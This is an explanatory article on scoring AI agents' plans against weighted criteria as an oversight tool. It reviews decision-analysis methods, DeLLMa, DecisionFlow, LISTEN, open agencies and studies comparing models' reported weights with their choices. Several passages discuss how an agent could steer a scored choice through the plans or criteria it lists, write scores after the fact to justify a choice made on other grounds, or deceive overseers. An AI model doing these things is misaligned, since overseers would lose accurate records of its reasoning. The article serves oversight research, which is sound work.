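# Scoring agent plans on stated criteria as a means of oversight

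## What is a score record, and what would make it useful?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It works in a loop and, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines it, determines independently how to do the task. Its overseer is the person, team or body responsible for checking what it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that once agents carry out long chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one.

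Requiring the agent to compare possible plans in writing before it acts can give the overseer something shorter to check. The agent lists several plans and scores each one on every one of a few named criteria, such as cost or the safety of the data. Each criterion has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in a plan's total. A score record is the stored table of plans, criteria, scores, weights and totals, along with the plan chosen. A reviewer reads it on the overseer's behalf.

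The technique comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ in several respects. Governments applied it to roads, waste sites and research budgets long before anyone tried it on AI agents. Eric Drexler's essay on "open agencies" anticipated the newer use. It describes a system in which generative models write many plans, independent mechanisms compare them, and separate agents carry out the selected plan in small steps. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and the Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Neither calls for scores, but a score record is one orderly way to keep the rejected plans.

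### The additive rule

The usual way to turn scores into a ranking is a weighted sum:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3) + …

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, gives the same formula, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

Suppose an agent must move a customer database to a new server. Plan A, a staged copy, leaves 99% of the records recoverable if the move fails, takes the service down for 60 minutes and costs $400. Plan B, a direct switch, leaves 97% recoverable, takes the service down for 20 minutes and costs $200. The weights are 0.60 for recoverability, 0.25 for downtime and 0.15 for cost.

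Percentages, minutes and dollars cannot be added together, so each estimate must first be converted to a score between 0 and 1. For recoverability, 0% scores 0 and 100% scores 1. For downtime, 120 minutes scores 0 and no downtime scores 1. For cost, $1,000 scores 0 and $0 scores 1. These end points stay the same whichever plans are compared. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls such scales global and contrasts them with local scales, which run from the worst to the best available option and would give different totals here.

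| Criterion and weight | Score of plan A | Weight × score, A | Score of plan B | Weight × score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability, 0.60 | 99 / 100 = 0.990 | 0.594 | 97 / 100 = 0.970 | 0.582 |
| Downtime, 0.25 | (120 − 60) / 120 = 0.500 | 0.125 | (120 − 20) / 120 = 0.833 | 0.208 |
| Cost, 0.15 | (1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.600 | 0.090 | (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.800 | 0.120 |
| Total | | 0.809 | | 0.910 |

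Plan B wins by 0.101. It loses 0.012 on recoverability but gains 0.083 on downtime and 0.030 on cost. Decision analysts call it compensation when good scores on some criteria make up for a bad score on another.

The weights and scales together also determine how much of one criterion offsets another. One percentage point of recoverability adds 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the total, and each minute of downtime subtracts 0.25 / 120, or about 0.002. One point of recoverability therefore offsets just under three minutes of downtime, or $40 in cost. In a database of a million customers, plan B would lose 20,000 more records than plan A if the move failed, but under these numbers six minutes less downtime is enough to offset that loss. An overseer might well have agreed to a weight of 0.60 on recoverability, which seems cautious, without agreeing to that tradeoff.

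The overseer can set a veto, a minimum level on one criterion that no other score can make up for, when no amount of saved time would justify such a loss. A minimum of 98% recoverability would rule out plan B before the scores were added.

According to the Government Analysis Function, the additive rule is valid only when the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. The rule does not fit if, for example, the overseer would pay $100 to save 20 minutes only when nearly all the records are safe. A warning sign, according to the guide, is a person answering a question about preferences with "it depends". The zero on such scales is also usually arbitrary, so totals can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio, and it would be wrong to read the table as showing that plan B is 12% better. The rule is popular despite these limits. Edwards (1976), in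 *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, defended it on the ground that theory, simulation and experience all suggest that weighted averages come very close to far more complicated formulas, and people find them much easier to understand.

### Binding and descriptive scoring

Two agents can store identical score tables even though their plans were chosen differently. In binding scoring, ordinary program code reads the table and picks the plan with the highest total. In descriptive scoring, the agent picks a plan itself and reports scores alongside it.

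When scoring is binding, a reviewer can infer that the recorded weights decided between the plans, given the recorded scores, and anyone can repeat the selection. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested a version of this with a prototype that filters an agent's options by policy, selects one and stores a "decision artifact", which records the goal, the policies in force, the candidates, and the rejected alternatives with the reasons. An auditor could answer all six of Chernov's questions from the artifact, but only two from an ordinary log of admitted and refused requests, which doesn't list alternatives. Chernov could also re-derive every decision from its artifact alone. The evaluation left out the ranking stage, however, because the test cases had pass-or-fail verdicts and no correct ranking to compare with. The result supports the claim that a reviewer can replay a binding choice, but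 not that the scores used in a ranking can be trusted.

That gap matters because an agent that writes the list of plans and the estimates still has a lot of influence over the outcome, even when scoring is binding. If the agent had estimated plan A's downtime at 10 minutes instead of 60, A's total would have been 0.913 and the code would have picked A. The code would also have picked A if the agent had left plan B off the list.

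A reviewer can infer less from descriptive scoring. If the table ranks plan B above plan A but the agent carries out plan A, something outside the table determined its choice. The reviewer learns very little if the agent carries out plan B, because it may have chosen that plan first and then produced scores to match.

Human organisations mostly keep the analysis separate from the choice, and do so deliberately. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, treats the final choice as a separate stage because no technique can include every judgement the decision needs, such as one about political impact. The US Department of Energy's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization* (1986) scored five possible sites for a nuclear waste repository and stated that the study would not be the sole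 basis for the department's recommendation. Tenders come closer to the binding model, since a buyer can fix the criteria and weights before any bids exist. The argument for leaving room for judgement is weaker for an agent than for a minister, because the agent's judgement is what the overseer is trying to check. The argument still has some force, because a binding rule that omits a criterion will pick the wrong plan whenever that criterion matters.

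### The case for score records, and the main doubt

In the best-known argument for explicit weights, Edwards observed that disputes over public policy usually come down to values and to differences of degree. For example, both sides want industry and clean air but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. If they don't state their weights, they repeat the same argument in every new case. Stating them lets each party see how and how much it differs from the others, and the gap often narrows.

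In the database example, a score record would help locate a reviewer's disagreement more precisely than a paragraph of prose in favour of plan B. A reviewer who prefers plan A could argue that recoverability deserves a weight above 0.93, with the weights on downtime and cost kept in their present proportion. Or they could accept the weights and argue that plan B's recoverability is below about 80%, not 97%. A reviewer who believes neither would have to object to the scales or the list of criteria.

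With explicit numbers, a reviewer can also recompute the totals and compare decisions over time. If recoverability carries a weight of 0.60 in March and 0.30 in June for the same kind of job, anyone who compares the two records can see the change and ask about it. After the move, the overseer can check the forecast of 20 minutes against the downtime that customers actually had. These checks depend on what the system stores. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes actions that merely appear in a log from actions that a reader can reconstruct, and gives the example of a database call logged without its arguments or the data it returned. Similarly, a reader could not reconstruct the scoring from a record that kept the two totals but dropped the estimates of 60 and 20 minutes.

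The Department for Communities and Local Government lists similar advantages over informal judgement, including openness, criteria that others can challenge, and an audit trail. Some researchers hope for the same benefits with language models. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) combines a model with a long-established method of weighting criteria, and concludes that the structure "transforms opaque model outputs into auditable decision processes."

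That conclusion overlooks that, in the official guidance, the numbers come from different people. The Government Analysis Function has subject experts estimate how each option performs and tells them to set aside their own preferences. The decision-makers supply the weights, and a reviewer independent of the programme checks the work. An agent that fills in the whole table does the work of both the experts and the decision-makers, and often it keeps the record too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent under control frequently records its own approvals, and that its actions may leave no trace outside its own log.

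The main doubt is therefore that a neat table can justify a choice made on other grounds. Decision analysts have had a similar worry for decades. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, sorted criticisms of the field into three levels: that the method may not improve real decisions much, that breaking a problem down and reassembling it may distort it or squeeze out "soft" considerations, and that the process may lend legitimacy to decisions whose underlying values are questionable. The database table is open to the complaint about distortion because it omits the chance that each plan fails, which an engineer would probably ask about first. When an agent produces the table, the scores may also have played no part in its choice. The Singapore Consensus cites research by Anthropic, an AI developer, which suggests that the reasoning a model writes out is not always faithful to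 the reasoning behind its answer. Putting the written reasoning in a table does not guarantee that it is more faithful.

### Five tests of usefulness

Whether a score record helps an overseer is something people can measure. A useful record would pass five tests.

1. The record matches what drove the choice. Under descriptive scoring, a researcher can estimate from many choices how much each criterion really counted, and compare these inferred weights with the ones the agent reports. Under binding scoring the weights match by construction, and suspicion shifts to the scores and the list of plans.

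2. The record is stable under irrelevant changes. Listing plan B before plan A, or rewording a criterion without changing its meaning, should leave the totals alone. This is a real hurdle for current models. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language-model agents choose between pairs of ways to run an emergency department, and the choices depended largely on which option came first. They also note that no outside reference exists against which to check weights that a model produces, which leaves internal checks like this one to carry much of the load.

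3. The scores carry separate information. Three columns are worth having only if they hold three judgements. If an overall liking for plan B has spread into all its scores, an effect psychologists call halo, the table repeats one impression three times. A simple check is to raise plan A's cost from $400 to $700 and ask the agent to score it again. The cost score should fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and the other two should not move.

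4. The record survives pressure to look good. Once developers train agents on their scores, or overseers approve plans because of them, high scores pay off whether or not they are true. The check has to come from evidence the agent does not write. For downtime, that could be the log of a separate monitoring service.

5. A reviewer catches more bad plans with the record than without it. The direct way to find out is to give two groups of reviewers the same plans, some of them bad, show the score records to one group only, and count both the bad plans each group stops and the good ones it stops by mistake.

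A record could do well on the other four tests and still not help reviewers. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes being able to reconstruct what an agent did (auditability) from being able to understand it (legibility). It also reports that developers describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated confirmation requests start to approve them without scrutiny. A fatigued reviewer may see 0.910 against 0.809 and approve plan B without considering the 20,000 records involved. Conversely, a record with unfaithful weights may still help if it brings up a plan the reviewer had not thought of. Chernov's count of six questions out of six does not show whether a record helps reviewers, because an auditor can answer all six about a bad plan that went ahead.

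## How do current systems make a language model score its options?

A language model choosing between options usually recommends one and gives some reasons. Several research groups have used models within procedures from decision theory, which split the choice into steps and produce numbers at each one. The designs differ in who supplies the options, scores and weights, and in whether the numbers determine the choice.

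### DeLLMa: utilities fitted to a model's rankings

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant for decisions that depend on things nobody knows yet. The user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some background text. In one test, a Californian farmer with ten acres asks which fruit to plant next year to earn the most, and the background is a US Department of Agriculture report with current prices and yields. The system then takes four steps.

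1. List the unknowns. The model names factors that could affect the goal, such as drought, and a few possible values for each. A "state" is one combination of values, or one way the year could turn out.

2. Forecast them. For each value the model picks one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code turns the phrases into probabilities with a fixed conversion table. It treats the factors as independent, which drought and crop yields are not, to keep the computation simple.

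3. Elicit preferences. Code draws states at random according to the forecast, pairs them with every action, and gives the model shuffled batches of pairs, such as "apples, continued drought". The model ranks each batch by how well it serves the farmer's goal. Code breaks the rankings into pairwise comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that gives each item a number so that items with higher numbers tend to win. That number is the pair's utility.

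4. Maximise expected utility. Code averages each action's utility over the sampled states and returns the action with the highest average.

The last step estimates this sum:

expected utility of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × utility of the action in that state)

In an invented example, drought has a probability of 0.7. Apples have a utility of 0.4 in a drought and 0.7 otherwise, so their expected utility is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49. Avocados have utilities of 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.48, so apples score higher. If the probability of drought were 0.5, avocados would score higher, with 0.60 to apples' 0.55.

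The scoring is binding because code makes the final selection. But unlike the score table for the database move, the output has no criteria. A reviewer could see that the model preferred apples to avocados in a drought, but not how much price counted relative to yield. The reviewer would also have a lot to read, since four fruits with 64 sampled states each produce 256 utilities.

Liu and colleagues compared DeLLMa with asking the model directly, with a majority vote over several answers, and with a chain of prompts in which the model lists the unknowns, estimates their chances and then makes the decision itself. They report gains of up to 40% (apparently percentage points) in accuracy, the share of problems in which the system picked the action that turned out best. On the fruit problems, DeLLMa reached 73.3% with its largest samples, while o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at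 length before it answers, reached 33.3%. In a second task, choosing which stock to hold for December 2023, DeLLMa reached 64.2% and o1-preview 35.0%.

The 120 problems in each task provide less evidence than their number suggests. The fruit problems are all the possible lists of two or more fruits from the same seven, and they share one year's prices and yields, so a single ranking of the seven fruits determines every answer. A system that could only recognise the best fruit would get at least 63 of the 120 right, while random guessing would get about 30%. The stock task has the same weakness because its problems all use the same seven stocks and the same month.

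In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecasts with equal probabilities, and its accuracy on the fruit problems fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems out of 120. Claude 3's accuracy fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but for GPT-4 most of the benefit seems to have come from the rankings. A reviewer of GPT-4's decisions might therefore have done better to check the rankings than the probabilities.

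The authors also tested the rankings against human judgement. They and five volunteers compared 412 pairs of outcomes, with the farmer's or investor's goal in front of them. The models agreed with these annotators 65% to 68% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (67%). This supports using the model as a stand-in for a typical annotator, but is weaker support for using it as a stand-in for a particular overseer.

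### DecisionFlow: a model that adds up its own scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DecisionFlow* that language models often give an answer and then construct an explanation for it. Their system has the model build something much closer to a score table before it answers. The model extracts the possible actions, the criteria that bear on the choice and any constraints, such as a rule that a medic can save only one patient. It weights each criterion between 0 and 1 by relevance to the goal, and the system drops any that fall below a cutoff. The remaining weights go into a formula that serves as the utility function. The model then scores the options, works out the totals, picks an option and writes a rationale.

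In one of their cases, a paramedic at a bombing can save either a bystander with severe fractures or the likely bomber, who has stopped breathing. The instructions call for a strongly utilitarian choice. The model scores the bystander 0.6 for medical condition and 0.1 for chance of survival, and the bomber 0.9 on both:

bystander = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625

bomber = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62

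The model chooses to treat the bomber. It weights survival at 0.85 for one patient and 0.9 for the other, which the ordinary additive rule does not allow. DecisionFlow deliberately allows a separate weight for each combination of option and criterion. One example prompt even uses partly different criteria for a rescue worker and a looter. The difference in weights is harmless in the bombing case, but it prevents a reviewer from working out a single rate at which one criterion offsets another. A model could also favour an option through its weights while scoring it accurately.

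Nothing forces the model to choose the option it scores highest. Chen and colleagues report a case in which the model calculated 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then declared the second optimal, an error that one line of code selecting the higher total would have prevented.

Using code did not improve accuracy overall. In a variant that passed the filtered table to a program for the final result, GPT-4o got 60.0% of DeLLMa's fruit and stock problems right, against 70.7% when the model finished the job itself. On 200 medical triage scenarios, it got 69.6% right with code and 79.3% without. Only Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with code, and only on the fruit and stock problems. Chen and colleagues describe this variant very briefly, so some other difference may explain the gap. If the tables were the same, the model's own choices must have drawn on something the tables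 left out. That would help accuracy but make the table a less reliable explanation of the model's choices.

The cutoff also had a large effect. GPT-4o averaged 79.3% on the triage scenarios with a cutoff of 0.3, but 61.5% at 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.1. The cutoff determines which criteria count at all, though an overseer could easily mistake it for a purely technical setting.

Three annotators checked each step in 80 cases. They judged the extraction of information correct in 95% of cases, the formula in 93% and the final decision step in 94%. They judged scoring and filtering, the step that produces the numbers a reviewer would read, correct in only 80%.

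Chen and colleagues also ran DeLLMa on GPT-4o, where it scored between 27% and 44% on the two tasks, depending on the configuration. They do not explain why these scores are lower than its published results with GPT-4, which were above 60%. The rerun suggests that DeLLMa's gains depend on the model and the details of the set-up, but it is not strong evidence against DeLLMa, because Chen and colleagues designed a rival system.

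### LISTEN: weights from a paragraph of priorities

DeLLMa and DecisionFlow handle short lists. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses choices among up to several thousand items, for people who can describe what they want but can't put numbers on it. The user writes a paragraph of priorities, for example that a direct flight matters and the airline does not.

In the version called LISTEN-U, the model turns the paragraph into a linear utility function, a weighted sum like the additive rule. It proposes a weight for each scored attribute, such as price or travel time. Code rescales the attributes to between 0 and 1, calculates each item's total and selects the item with the highest. The model then reads a full description of that item, including details left out of the sum, before criticising it and proposing new weights. In the main experiments, this process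 ran for 25 rounds.

Code alone selects the item, so the scores determine the winner in each round, but the model sees that winner before it sets the weights again. If an unscored detail in the product description leads the model to reject the winning headphones, it can raise the weight on battery life until another pair wins. The final weights would then reproduce the choice but misdescribe the user's priorities. A reviewer would need all 25 sets of weights and the winner each set produced to notice this.

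LISTEN-T uses a tournament instead of weights. The model picks a favourite from each of 24 random batches of 32 items, then picks an overall winner from the favourites, without giving any item a score. It sees at most 768 items. In one test, which had 4,938 exam timetables, the model saw fewer than one in six of them.

Jovine and colleagues tested both versions on two flight searches, a headphone purchase and the exam timetables. For each task, one experienced person wrote the priorities and ranked 11 to 16 of the items. Both versions tended to pick items nearer the top of that person's list than random selection, equal weights or a single request to rank everything did. Four other people tried the same task from the written priorities, and many of their top choices were not on the experienced person's list. A paragraph of priorities evidently leaves a lot unspecified, whether a person or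 a model has to turn it into weights.

The researchers also measured how well a weighted sum suits each problem, by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights and counting how often the top item was on the expert's list. It was on the list 34% of the time for one flight search and 0.15% of the time for the timetables. A weighted sum is a poor way to express a strict budget, which rules out any item over the limit. When the researchers removed the strict budget and the required features from the headphone priorities, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, and LISTEN-U's choices improved.

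### What the experiments measured

These experiments mostly measure whether the final choice was right, or close to an expert's. The same is true of *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, in which the model names the criteria, compares them in pairs to derive weights, scores the alternatives and picks one. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on legal questions rose from 73.3% to 81.7% in the best configuration, equivalent to five more correct answers out of 60. Llama 3 and Mistral did much worse when they had to follow the method in a single prompt than when they answered directly.

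Accuracy matters to an overseer, but an accurate system can still be hard to check. DecisionFlow's best result on the fruit problems was 76.7%, and its wrong choices also came with scores and a rationale. Liu and colleagues describe DeLLMa as "human-auditable" because a user can inspect the forecasts and utilities, but they did not test whether users who inspect them find mistakes. DecisionFlow's annotators came closest to doing a reviewer's job, but nobody compared them with annotators who saw only the final answer. None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more bad decisions with the scores than without them, or whether the weights a model reports match the ones behind its choices.

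The models are also old. DeLLMa's main results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and its baselines scored close to random guessing. Current models reason far better, so scoring may improve their accuracy much less. The argument for scoring would then rest more heavily on its benefit to oversight, which has not been measured.

### The open agency model

Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* applies a similar division of steps to whole institutions. In an open agency, separate systems propose, compare and carry out plans, whereas advanced AI is often pictured as a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and acts. People set the goal and choose a plan with help from systems that criticise the proposals. The work then has a schedule and a budget, and independent monitors check progress and prompt revisions.

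The same powerful model could fill every role, as long as the roles stay separate. One system has to hand its plan to another, so something other than the plan's author must be able to read it, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. This arrangement suits slow work that needs many skills, such as developing a drug. For driving a car, Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic. Drexler does not dismiss concerns about the danger from single agents, however. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which the importance of those concerns is "assumed, not debated".

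One commenter on the essay objected that an open agency would be too slow to stop a hostile AI and perhaps too expensive to compete. Another replied that models can do the evaluating, which makes the system fast, and that using 10 to 20 times the hardware is acceptable wherever the user is accountable for harm. But if models rather than people also make the selection, the agency becomes another automated system for someone to oversee.

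The first commenter also doubted that a system made of well-behaved models would itself behave well, since any such system is under strong pressure to obtain a larger budget. A respondent answered that a model that deceives leaves a disagreement in the log, and that people will stop using a model they catch. The first commenter pointed out that this addresses lying by individual models but not the drift of the whole system. The respondent then proposed clusters of models that check each other's plans, along with a check against human preferences. That would catch a clearly unacceptable plan, but probably not a gradual drift in which every step looks reasonable. A later comment compared the problem to harmful corporations staffed by good people.

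According to the same later comment, a written plan is never enough, and overseers must also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity as it writes the plan. Drexler's requirement that other systems can read the plan only partly addresses this concern, because a plan can describe its steps clearly without stating its purpose.

The last objection is that a choice conveys little about the chooser's preferences. Picking one item from a list of N gives log₂ N bits of information about them. Even a choice among four billion proposals, about the most anyone could feasibly read, gives only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a single proposal runs to kilobytes. When an agent lists four plans, the choice gives two bits, so nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from its author. The commenter would rely more on repeated feedback, in which people compare two proposals at a time over many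 rounds. Stated criteria and weights help for a similar reason, because they apply to every plan, including those nobody has written yet.

### Where discretion goes when scoring is binding

| Design | Who lists the options | Who scores them | Who sets the weights | Is the scoring binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | The user | The model ranks outcomes and code fits utilities | No criterion weights; the model's forecasts weight the states | Yes |
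| DecisionFlow | The user's description, from which the model extracts them | The model | The model, guided by a goal or principle the user states | No, the model picks |
| LISTEN-U | An outside source, such as a flight search | Code, from recorded data | The model, again in each round | Yes, in each round |
| LISTEN-T | An outside source | Nobody; the model picks winners | Nobody | No scores to bind |
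| Open agency | Several generative models | Separate critics, not necessarily in numbers | People set goals, not necessarily numerical weights | No, people choose |

When scoring is binding, a large enough change in one weight can change which option is chosen. The agent still influences the list of options and their scores, and it can also affect the total through the criteria it raises.

In the database move, plan B, the direct switch, won by 0.910 to 0.809. Suppose the agent also brings up ease of undoing the move as a criterion, and scores plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.3 on it. The overseer gives it a weight of 0.20 and reduces the other weights by a fifth, which keeps their proportions. Plan A now gets 0.8 × 0.809 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.827, and plan B gets 0.8 × 0.910 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.788. Plan A wins because the agent brought up the new criterion, though both the agent and the overseer may have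 chosen every number honestly. If the agent had not mentioned it, the record would not have shown that a criterion was missing.

DeLLMa and LISTEN-U give the model discretion over different things. In DeLLMa, the user fixes the list of actions, and the model influences the result by naming the unknowns and ranking the outcomes. In LISTEN-U, a search engine supplies the flights and their prices, so the model can't invent a cheap flight or hide an expensive one, but it controls the weights. An overseer who fixed the weights in advance and took both options and scores from outside sources would leave the agent very little influence over the result. That is feasible for booking flights, but an agent with an open-ended task usually has to write its own plans, and no database lists how much downtime a new plan would cause.

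Asking more models does not necessarily solve the problem. Boresta and colleagues describe a procedure by Vahidnia that inspired part of their system. It collects weights from several instances of a language model, removes outliers and moves the remaining weights toward the average until agreement stabilises. Because the procedure produces the agreement, the agreement is weak evidence that the weights are the ones an overseer would want.

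### What agent systems of 2026 record

The logs of current agents mostly contain things other than scored plans. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists model interactions, tool use and messages between agents as what such logs need to capture. A rejected plan may appear there if the model wrote about it. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that when a choice is embedded in a reasoning trace, someone must identify the alternatives and the criterion before anyone can assess the choice independently.

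Some newer designs log rejected proposals. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a supervising agent accepts or declines each proposal its subagents make. It records each decision in a permanent entry, with either the rule the proposal would have broken or a proof that all the rules still hold. This makes refusals hard to hide. But each entry covers only one proposal, so a reader can learn that an accepted plan was permissible but not whether a better one was available.

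Chernov's prototype compares alternatives. In the running example, a compliance officer requests a regulatory report on a dataset, and the candidates include the dataset's own summary function, a service hosted in the US, a cheaper cloud model and a job on the organisation's own machines. Policies on data location, access and cost eliminate some candidates, and the system is then meant to rank the rest. It records the version of each policy and the conditions at the time, so that a later auditor doesn't judge the choice by newer rules.

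The prototype's filtering matched the published verdict in all 42 cases it could encode from one library of policies, but its rule language could express only 28 of that library's 49 policies. A second library exposed three defects, one of which would have inverted every authorisation policy. Chernov did not measure the generation or ranking of candidates, the two stages where an agent's discretion would matter most.

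## Do the weights an agent reports match those behind its choices?

Under descriptive scoring, the weights an agent reports are a claim about how it decides. One record is not enough to check that claim. In the database example, plan B, the direct switch, beats plan A under the weights given, but it would also win if all three criteria counted equally. A larger set of choices rules out many more possible weightings, and several research groups have used such sets to test what language models report about their own decisions.

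### Inferring weights from choices

The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates how the differences between two options change the chance of picking the first. With three criteria, the formula is:

probability of choosing plan A = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b0 + (b1 × d1) + (b2 × d2) + (b3 × d3)

Each d is plan A's score on one criterion minus plan B's. The coefficients b1 to b3 measure how strongly each difference affects the choice. A computer searches for the coefficients that would have made the agent's actual choices most likely. The constant b0 measures any general preference for the plan listed first. Boresta and colleagues found this preference to be strong in choices about an emergency department.

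Suppose an overseer collects 200 of an agent's choices between ways to move a database, and the regression gives coefficients of 8 for recoverability, 10 for downtime and 2 for cost, with b0 at zero. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 20, gives inferred weights of 0.4 for recoverability, 0.5 for downtime and 0.1 for cost.

| Criterion | Reported weight | Fitted coefficient | Inferred weight | Plan A's score minus plan B's | Coefficient × difference |
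|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | 0.60 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.16 |
| Downtime | 0.25 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.333 | −3.33 |
| Cost | 0.15 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.200 | −0.40 |

The last column adds up to −3.57, which gives plan A about a 3% chance of being chosen. Plan B also scores higher under the reported weights, so this choice looks fine. But suppose a plan C costs the same as plan B, saves another 10 minutes of downtime and leaves five percentage points fewer of the records recoverable. Under the reported weights, plan C loses 0.030 on recoverability and gains only 0.021 on downtime. Under the fitted coefficients, it loses 0.40 and gains 0.83, so the agent would pick it over plan B about 61% of the time and put 50,000 more records at risk in a database of a million customers.

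Only the ratios between coefficients are comparable with reported weights. If all the coefficients were twice as large, the agent would rank the plans in the same order and pick the higher-ranked one more consistently. The method also needs choices in which the criteria don't always favor the same plan. If every quick plan in the set is also cheap, a regression can't show whether the agent cares about time or money.

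### Random weights trained into GPT-4o

A model can describe its weights accurately without knowing anything about how it decides. If asked how much ceiling height matters in a condo, it can answer from general knowledge of what people like, and that knowledge probably shapes its choices too. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess.

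The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five criteria, and each criterion had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Code calculated which option had the higher weighted sum. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 such choices for each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training examples.

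To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and inferred the weights by logistic regression. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. In separate conversations, the models then considered similar choices and reported only how heavily they weighted each criterion, so they could not work out the weights from their earlier choices.

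The reported weights correlated with the inferred weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. As a control, Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the invented preferences. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at .10 and −.01, so general knowledge explains very little of the result.

A correlation of .54 is impressive evidence of self-knowledge but not very reassuring for an overseer, because much of it could come from knowing only the direction of each preference. If the weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that got every sign right but gave every weight the same size would correlate with them at about .87. With only 81% of the signs right, the correlation would still be .54. An overseer of a database move already knows that less downtime is better and needs to know how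 much weight the agent gives it. On the other hand, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in that estimate would lower the correlation even if the reports were perfect.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for 50 of the decision-makers, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75.

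The third experiment examined preferences the models already had. It used 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom the models had not been trained on any preferences. The researchers inferred the models' default weights from 100 choices for each decision-maker. Training on the original decision-makers' weights raised the correlation between reported and inferred weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

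This is closer to an overseer's situation, since nobody deliberately trained most of an agent's weights into it. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because general knowledge about Valjean could guide both the choice and the report. Some of the gain may also come from learning what the scale means. The prompt asked how heavily the model weighted each criterion "on a scale from -100 to 100" and did not explain that a negative number means the chooser wants less of something.

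### Naming the criterion that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the one criterion that mattered most, rather than report a full set of weights. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that reasons little or not at all. None had special training for the task.

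The options were drugs, public policies or software, each rated low, medium or high on four criteria. For drugs, the criteria were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was the best outcome for patients over five years. Each option was better than the other on at least one criterion, so every choice involved a trade-off. For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others.

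The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that weighted all four criteria equally predicted 69.2%, so the models had fairly stable priorities of their own. To find what drove a particular choice, Freedman and Toni multiplied each coefficient by the difference between the options on that criterion, as in the last column of the database table. They treated the criterion that contributed most to the predicted choice as the inferred driver. The model named that criterion 61.0% of the time.

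That figure makes the models look worse than they were. In about 20% of cases, the model chose the option the regression had not predicted, and a criterion that favours one option can't be the main reason for choosing the other. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore have scored only about 80%.

Results also vary widely around the average. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the inferred driver in 85.2% of policy choices, close to the 89.0% ceiling set by how well the regression predicted that model's choices. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in only 36.8% of software choices, although its choices were almost as predictable. Reasoning raised the match rate in all three themes for both GPT-5 models and Qwen, but the reasoning version of Ministral did worse than the ordinary one. An overseer can't assume that a result for one model and task applies to another.

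Freedman and Toni also tested a method closer to a score record. In a fresh conversation, the model scored each criterion from 0 to 1 by how decisive the difference between the options was, and code added up the scores for each side. The highest-scoring criterion matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, no better than when the model was asked directly. The scoring was more repeatable, though. When the same problem was reordered and run again, pairs of runs agreed on the top criterion 68.7% of the time, against 62.4% for direct answers. A reviewer who reruns the scoring and gets the same table learns that the method is consistent, but not that the table explains the choice.

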